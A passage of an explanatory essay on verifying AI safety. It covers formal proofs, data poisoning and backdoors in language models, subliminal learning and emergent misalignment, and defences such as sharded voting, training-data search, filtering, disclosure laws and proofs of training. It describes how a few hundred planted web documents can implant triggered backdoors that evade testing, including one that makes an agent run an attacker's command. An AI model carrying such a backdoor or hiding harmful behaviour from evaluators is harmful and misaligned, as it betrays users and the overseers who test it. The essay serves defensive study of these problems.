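Other critics described a problem that arises even when everything involved is software. A program might send someone else's database a series of ordinary requests that triggers an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the verifier would need the code of every system the program might reach. Proving that a program can resist attacks is much easier than proving that it can't damage anything else, because the verifier already has the code needed to prove resistance.

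Omohundro replied that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove. He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering uses tested models and design rules based on those laws.

The point about design is good, but the point about physics is weaker. Critics noted that engineers can't start from the basic laws and calculate, for example, exactly how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximations suited to one job and correct them with measurements. A proof based on these approximations can be useful, but it is no more certain than the measurements.

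In the same debate, Omohundro described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware against specified kinds of attack. That is more realistic than proving that an AI will behave safely everywhere. One critic replied that a hostile AI could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

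They also disagreed about how much work verification would take. Engineers rarely verify software formally because it takes so much work, and Omohundro expected AI to change this. In 2024 he cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. The results OpenAI has published with Lean proofs suggest the experts were about right. Faster proofs make verified software more practical, but the facts about human biology would still be missing.

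### Code, machines and conversation

The proponents' case is strongest for code. A programmer can state that a program never reads outside its own memory, and the rules of the programming language provide most of the world model. A proof then rules out a class of attacks, whichever model wrote the program. The remaining risks are in the compiler, the hardware and whatever the specification left out. Proving a component is often worthwhile when many other programs rely on it.

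For a machine with a limited job, the proof depends on how well engineers know the machine and how much room for error they allow. The owner of the water tank could add an overflow pipe, so that a wrong estimate of the flow wouldn't flood the building. An insulin controller is harder to prove safe. Engineers can prove that it never exceeds a maximum dose set by a doctor, but not that each dose is right, because a patient's response changes with food, exercise and illness.

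Critics also argued that an AI that needs a proof for every action would be too limited to compete with one that doesn't. That may be true of a general assistant, but the operator of a power station has more reason to accept the limits and already works under rules that forbid many actions.

Proofs can cover only parts of an open conversation. A chatbot could attach a Lean proof to a claim about prime numbers, or software could check that a suggested dose is within the range in a drug reference. Filters such as VALID and C-SafeGen can bound the probability of particular texts or the average risk score. But if a lonely user asks whether to stop speaking to their family, the effect of the answer depends on the user, the family and what the user left out. A verifier would need a model of all three and a definition of good advice.

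## Poisoned training data that testing does not reveal

Nothing like Lean's kernel checks most of what a chatbot says, so users depend on what the model learned in training. Much of that comes from web pages, which anyone can write. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents on the web and hopes that a developer collects them. The attacker often aims to implant a backdoor and chooses the trigger that activates it.

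### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment on such poisoning up to that time. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch and tried to give them a harmless backdoor that would make them write gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger.

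The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers normally trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

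They measured success by perplexity, which is how hard a text's tokens are to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which made the text noticeably worse.

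The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, while the models wrote normally without it. The number of documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes, since 250 had a weaker effect on the smallest model than on the others.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

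Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so we can calculate how many of them would make up that share.

| Model | Training text | Documents in a 0.1% share | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 7,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 250 |

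For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the pattern holds, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more clean text, and a larger collection gives an attacker more places to plant it.

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset their extra clean text, but clean text made little difference even when model size stayed the same. The models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whether they trained on half or twice the usual amount of text.

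Having so few poisoned documents also makes them hard to find by sampling the data. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on about 155 million documents, of which one in 620,000 was poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

An attacker can easily write 250 documents, but getting them into the training data is harder. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of entering the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. According to the paper, automation makes this feasible.

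The largest models in the 2025 experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviour they were taught, producing gibberish, is a simple one. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as getting round safety guardrails, which earlier work found harder to implant. The experiment also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

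They did test a more harmful backdoor in that later stage, known as fine-tuning, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with dangerous requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But fine-tuning data usually comes from the developer or its contractors, so an outsider would find it harder to poison than web data.

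### Follow-up experiments in 2026

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers tested a dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run the attacker's command on the user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the web text used to train three small models from scratch, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The table shows how often the backdoor worked when poison made up 0.1% of the text.

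| Model | Trigger that can occur in everyday work | Rare trigger that an attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. This makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single try. For example, if every attempt had an 8% chance of success, the figure would be about 93%.

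The experiment shows that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean training, but not that 250 documents are enough to create one. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a larger model also gets more clean data.

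Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. When the prompt did not contain the trigger, poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of responses.

In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) also found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the minimum number needed, success also depended on the random seed, and the usual measure of training progress did not reveal the backdoor.

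The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted in a small Qwen model during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor, so a developer can't assume that later training will remove one.

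A drop in general quality is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that damage to a model's performance on clean text depends on the poisoned share of the data. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to create a backdoor, that share shrinks as the training data grows, and any visible damage should shrink with it.

### Why random testing misses a trigger

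Suppose a trigger is five particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10²⁵ possible sequences of that length, and a prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 996 of them, so the chance that it includes the trigger is about one in 10²². At a billion prompts a second, a tester would need about 300,000 years to run 10²² prompts.

A common trigger phrase would turn up much sooner in real prompts than in random strings, but one that nobody types by accident may never turn up. A model with a backdoor could therefore pass a test of 30 million ordinary conversations, even though an attacker could set the backdoor off every time.

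Forecasting rare failures doesn't help much either. Jones and colleagues' method extrapolates from prompts that came close to producing a harmful answer, and there may be no such prompts for a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, also warns that a model might pass safety evaluations and still have dangerous hidden abilities. A tester with the weights could search them for a backdoor instead, but for some networks even that search can fail.

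### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A bank might pay another company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company could build in a backdoor, then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

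Their first theorem is about a tester who can run the program but can't see inside it. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. "Efficient" here means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

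The second theorem gives the tester the weights and the training data as well, but it covers only two simple kinds of network.

| Network | What it does | Problem that has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Passes the input through randomly chosen waves and learns how to combine the results | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
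| Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | Does the same with randomly weighted ReLUs | Finding a hidden group of points, all linked to each other, in a random web of links |

Most cryptographers believe the lattice problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. If they are hard, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network of the first kind from a clean one. An efficient checker meant to certify that these networks have no backdoor would therefore approve backdoored ones about as often as clean ones. To avoid ever approving a backdoored network, it would have to reject nearly every clean one.

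The second theorem doesn't cover language models, which have many layers and learn the weights in all of them. It also requires a dishonest trainer who tampers with the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only plant documents on the web can't do that, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to think poisoning is weaker. Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to decide which prompts are triggers, and the rule affects training only by determining which examples get the bad response. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of similar examples can repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery.

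However, the defender needs examples of prompts that set off the backdoor. A developer who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, so the result offers little help in discovering that a backdoor exists.

### Harmless-looking data

Because testing a model can miss poisoned training data, a developer might check all the data instead. That would catch documents full of gibberish, but some data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything suspicious. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps.

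1. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and software discards any response that contains anything else.
3. The researchers train another copy of the model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before, although its new training data never mentions an animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

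Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers at a time. Qwen originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the researchers used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both, the rate reached 97.9%. But when they trained with Qwen's default prompt and tested with the ChatGPT prompt or an empty one, the rate never exceeded 20%.

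The effect also depended on how the researchers trained the student. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also did not appear for dolphins or in Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. They couldn't check this for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

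The teacher and student usually have to come from the same original model for a trait to pass between them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a recent exception where a trait passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits and found that a teacher with one trait could also pass on related ones.

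A love of wolves is harmless, and an effect this fragile would not spread a dangerous trait reliably. But developers often train one model on another's output, and these experiments show that someone could read every line of that output and miss its effect on the second model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers have to use the model itself to find the patterns, since people can't see them. One way is to compare the model's internal activity before and after training.

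### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes an auditor can see what is wrong with the data but can't tell how widely it will affect the model's behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that contained insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), these models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

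Training on secure code didn't cause this, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so what the model learned seems to have depended on the context as well as the code. An auditor who only checked the code for security holes would have found them in both the harmful dataset and the educational one.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is broad but affects some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which ones. That could help testers choose questions, but a few harmless answers from a fine-tuned model are still weak evidence about its answers to other questions.

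### A vote among separately trained models

Since neither tests nor inspection can rule out poisoned data, a developer could limit the effect of a few poisoned documents. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) do this in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* by splitting the training data into separate parts (shards) and training one model on each. The models then vote on every output.

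Each document belongs to only one shard, so poisoning it can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst, which is that a single poisoned document gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. If the attacker moves a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The winner is therefore certain to survive k changed documents if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

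Suppose a bank's assistant consists of 20 models, and a customer asks it to pay a bill. Fourteen models vote to pay the bill, five to check the balance and one to close the account. Paying the bill wins by nine votes, so the result can survive four changed documents.

| Documents changed | Pay the bill | Check the balance | Close the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
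| 5 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The developer doesn't have to start with clean data. If up to four of the documents are already poisoned, removing the poison would not change the result.

The bank may care less about an unnecessary balance check than about a closed account. To make "close the account" win, the attacker has to change at least seven documents, which would give that action eight votes against seven for paying the bill. Ghitu and Wicker's main contribution is a way to calculate this minimum for a particular harmful output. It is often higher than the minimum needed to change the output at all.

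### What the certificate covers and costs

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an assistant using software tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a small model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant use a different tool. The highest number possible with 500 models is about 250, so almost all the models must have chosen the same tool.

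The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A certificate can protect the system's wrong choices as well as its correct ones.

Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of examples an attacker would have to change fell to 163.

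Guarantees for ordinary text are shorter. A sentence is only as secure as its least secure token, because changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also tested three models on data about helpful and harmless answers, using 20 shards. With the best voting method, they could guarantee that changing one example would not alter about the first eight tokens of a response. For nine changed examples, the guarantee covered only about one token on average.

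The method also worked against a practical attack that was too large for the certificate to cover. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time on a group of 20.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had a backdoor from its web text, all 500 fine-tuned copies could inherit it and vote the same way. To protect against 250 poisoned web documents, a developer would need at least 501 models trained separately from scratch, even if the models always agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would leave about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, far smaller than any useful chatbot.

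The developer also has to calculate a separate certificate for each prompt. In principle, a certificate can cover a prompt that contains a trigger, as long as the attacker has poisoned few enough shards. But a tester can't check the margin on a trigger that nobody has found, and Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open challenge.

Whoever issues the certificate has to control the training, because they must split the data and train every model. A hospital that buys access to a finished chatbot can't issue one afterwards, even if it has the weights. It would have to trust the developer's account of the training or ask for proof of what data went into each model.

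## Published training data and proofs of what a model was trained on

A few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can check it for themselves. A leading example is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what the institute released:

- the text it used at each stage of training, including about 6 trillion tokens for the first and longest stage
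- the larger pool from which it chose that text, with 9 trillion tokens
- the examples it later used to turn the models into assistants
- copies of the weights saved throughout training, called checkpoints
- the code, training logs and tests.

The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. On reasoning tests it scored almost as well as Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size whose developer, Alibaba, keeps its training data secret.

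Published training data is no longer secret, but it is still too large for a person to read. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to get through 6 trillion tokens, so an auditor has to search the text with software.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds passages in a model's response that also appear word for word in its training data. They built it for OLMo 2, the previous generation of models, whose largest version was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

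OLMoTrace uses an index that Ai2 builds in advance. To build it, Ai2 takes the string that runs from each word in the training text to the end of the text, and sorts these strings alphabetically. For the text "the cat sat", the sorted strings are "cat sat", "sat" and "the cat sat". Strings that begin with the same words end up side by side, so software can find a phrase by halving the search range at each step. With 4.6 trillion entries, a search takes about 42 steps.

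If the whole phrase isn't in the index, the longest match for its opening is in one of the two entries next to where the phrase would be. A single lookup can therefore find the longest match that starts at a given token. OLMoTrace does this for every token in the response and keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance. In tests on responses averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds per response.

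An auditor can use the same kind of index to search for a particular hazard, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. The index would also help with poisoning, which random reading would probably miss, but only if the auditor knows the trigger phrase. A search for that phrase can find every document containing it within seconds.

An auditor can also check whether test questions leaked into the training data, and Ai2 publishes a program for this. If they did leak, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which rewards unrelated to the right answer improved a model as much as correct rewards did, because the model had already seen the test. Safety tests could have the same problem, since a model that has seen the test prompts with approved answers may do worse on new ones.

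### Why a match does not establish a cause

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace finds those words in several training documents. The model may have learned the fact from other documents. If many of them state it, the model would probably have given the same answer even if one of the matching documents had been left out of its training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of a response, or as evidence that the response is true.

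A document can also influence a response without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which often contained no renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matches, and the true source no longer ranked first. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the model did not learn something from its training data.

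To show that a training document caused a model's behavior, an auditor has to know what the model would have done without that document. The most direct way to find out is to train the model again without it. Researchers have also developed ways to estimate the answer without retraining. *TRAK* (2023) tested one on a small scale by fine-tuning a model on a set of abstracts, noting which facts it got right only after fine-tuning, and checking whether the method could find the abstracts that stated them. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, an older family of methods, too computationally demanding to use on trillions of tokens.

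### Retraining without hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which cut 8.4% of the documents (about 35 million) in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put back those that looked harmless.

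The researchers then gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge and are not dangerous themselves. The right-hand column excludes questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

| Training data | Correct, all questions | Correct, without the easily guessed questions |
|---|---|---|
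| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |

Random guessing would get 25%, but always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the full set right, so the filtered models' remaining scores may overstate their knowledge. When the models evaluated each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. Filtering had no apparent effect on their general abilities.

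The filtered models also resisted harmful retraining for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo a safeguard added after training. The experiment is better evidence that the data caused the behavior than any text match, because the researchers changed the data and measured the result. But it tested a whole category of documents, so it doesn't identify which of the 35 million mattered.

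The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up the information that had been filtered out. Attacks that combined supplying the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In other experiments that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge.

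A $476,000 contract covered all the training runs for *Deep Ignorance*. Repeating such an experiment on a larger model would cost much more. A single training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Few auditors could afford to retrain a model of that size for every suspicious category of text.

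Full publication also helps people with bad intentions. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, because these would have given others a ready-made set of texts on hazardous biology.

### What closed developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models already on the market when the rule took effect.

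A company has to name the main public datasets it used and list the websites that supplied the most text. Large companies must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Companies can report the total amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens would fall into the same band as a dataset thousands of times smaller.

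The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". It mainly helps copyright holders and others enforce their rights. A newspaper, for example, can use a summary to check whether a developer scraped its website. But a safety auditor needs to know what individual documents contain, and a summary might not even list the domains of small websites that hosted 250 poisoned pages.

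California's law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). These developers must publish a "high-level summary" of the training data in 12 categories, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" or specify how to protect trade secrets. The law also sets no specific penalty.

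OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published disclosures by the deadline, Mondaq reports. OpenAI's is a short summary that touches on each of the 12 categories, while Anthropic's is more structured, according to Goodwin (2026). But PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both gave broad descriptions and left out details of particular datasets. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to overturn the law. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to *California’s Data Transparency Law* by AI CERTs, a company that sells certifications.

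There is less evidence about compliance in the EU. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, offers a framework for grading the published summaries. An auditor couldn't use even a top-graded summary to search the data, look for leaked test questions or retrain the model. Outsiders also can't confirm from a summary that the company listed everything it used.

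### Checking a developer's account of its training

A developer could instead show its training data to an auditor in private. The auditor would then need to know that this was the data the model was trained on, not a cleaner set prepared for the audit. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure for checking this, called proof-of-training-data. The auditor could in principle repeat the training run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the procedure is meant to catch a dishonest developer with far less.

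1. The developer runs each document through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing a single character of the document gives a completely different code.
2. The developer joins all the codes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
3. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the documents.
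4. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
5. The auditor receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and tests whether the checkpoints fit the claimed data and order.

The hashes commit the developer to one dataset. Without them, a dishonest developer could start from the finished weights and make up an innocent-looking training history, for example by choosing convenient starting weights or arranging documents to push the model towards the desired result. With the seed, removing even one document after training changes the whole order, and the checkpoints no longer match. The seed should also make it harder to plant the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, because some of those require the trainer to tamper with the random numbers.

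### Tests for missing and added data

To tell real checkpoints from fake ones, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. They measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when a model predicts a text badly:

memorisation of a document = average loss on unused documents − loss on this document

The unused documents are those the seed excludes from training. A document's memorisation score jumps just after the model trains on it, then gradually falls. The auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows a jump for the documents that the developer claims to have trained on just before saving it.

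The same measure can reveal missing data. Suppose the jump is below a certain value for only 10% of unused documents. If the developer trained on every claimed document, perhaps 1% of them will fall below that value. If the developer skipped half of them, about 5.5% of all the claimed documents will fall below it, because the skipped ones behave like unused documents. The auditor can then divide 5.5% by 10% to estimate that the developer skipped at most about 55% of the documents in that part of the training. In the experiments, this test could distinguish honest training from a run that skipped 5% of the data.

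The test can't detect secret additions, because the auditor doesn't have the extra documents. But extra training usually moves the weights further, so the auditor can look for unusually large changes between checkpoints. To check a suspicious segment, the auditor can start from one checkpoint, train on the claimed documents and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly because of small hardware variations, so the auditor has to allow a tolerance.

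Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, dividing its training into 18 segments. They secretly added text to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Both additions produced a visible spike in the weight changes, and re-running the segment confirmed the additions.

The number of segments the auditor has to re-run depends on how the developer spread the extra data. If the data is in nine of the 18 segments, four re-runs chosen at random have about a 4% chance of missing it entirely. If it is all in one segment, they have a 78% chance of missing it, so the auditor has to rely on spotting the spike.

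The tests that don't involve re-running training use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, because the auditor can sample 1% of the documents. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have a mathematical proof that the procedure works. They tested it against known attacks and a few new ones, and someone may find other attacks.

The procedure also misses small additions to the training data, including those that plant backdoors. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up a far smaller share of the training text than the additions in these experiments. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the model generates much of its own data during training. For most chatbots, the procedure could therefore cover the initial training but not the whole process.

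### Proving a calculation without revealing it

Developers may be reluctant to show anyone their data, weights and code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, notes that encryption wouldn't solve this because the auditor would have to decrypt the weights to check them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem by letting a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers that went into it.

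The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and weights that makes it practically impossible to swap them later. The developer then writes the training as a huge set of equations and proves that the committed data and weights satisfy them.

Most of the computation in training a language model is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula that must agree with the previous one. The checker would almost certainly catch a developer who started with a false total. For steps that are awkward to write as sums, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct values.

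Choi and colleagues' tests can miss 250 secretly added documents. A zero-knowledge proof of the full training run would detect the addition, because the proof's equations would not hold if there were extra training steps. Detection would then depend on standard cryptographic assumptions rather than on an auditor choosing the right segments to check.

### The largest models so far

The difficulty is the computation needed to produce a proof. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that early work could prove training only for simple statistical models such as logistic regression. *zkDL* (2023) then proved each training update of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second. A later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues,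 2026).

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended such proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. That is the largest model size listed for training proofs in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a late-2026 review that Wang also co-wrote. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves that a model was fine-tuned correctly with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. The proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of how each additional weight should change, and the change itself.

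| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per training step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | 2 to 4 minutes per step |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds per 512-token test, with no training steps |

These times come from different hardware and kinds of network, so they aren't directly comparable.

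Xia and colleagues estimate that a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. At that rate, if a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps took about four minutes, proving it would take nearly three days. A hospital that wants evidence of how a supplier adapted a model might accept that delay. Checking a proof is much faster. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop verified the proof for a full fine-tuning run in about 0.2 seconds.

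Nobody has come close to proving how a large chatbot got all its weights, and Liang and colleagues call doing so impractical with current techniques. Olmo 3's initial training took about 47 days, so proving it with a thousandfold overhead would take about 130 years on the same computers. That figure is probably too low, because *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that proving an update to all the weights in a typical layer takes about ten times as many equations as proving an update to a few added ones.

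Their own system proves something easier. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how the model scored on it. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor reveals the test, the developer can't tune the model to pass. The auditor could include prompts the model should refuse, or measure how well it predicts a particular document. An unusually good prediction may mean the document was in the training data.

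zkLLMPoT provides a way to run a trustworthy test on secret weights. Despite the "proof of training" in its title, it doesn't establish what data the model was trained on. Drawing conclusions about prompts outside the test still requires a confidence bound. The prototype also rounds the weights to whole numbers, so the model it tests may behave slightly differently from the one users get.

### What a training proof leaves open

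A complete proof of training would show that particular weights came from particular data by a particular procedure. It would identify the data only by its fingerprint, so data that nobody has examined could consist entirely of bomb-making manuals and the proof would still be valid.

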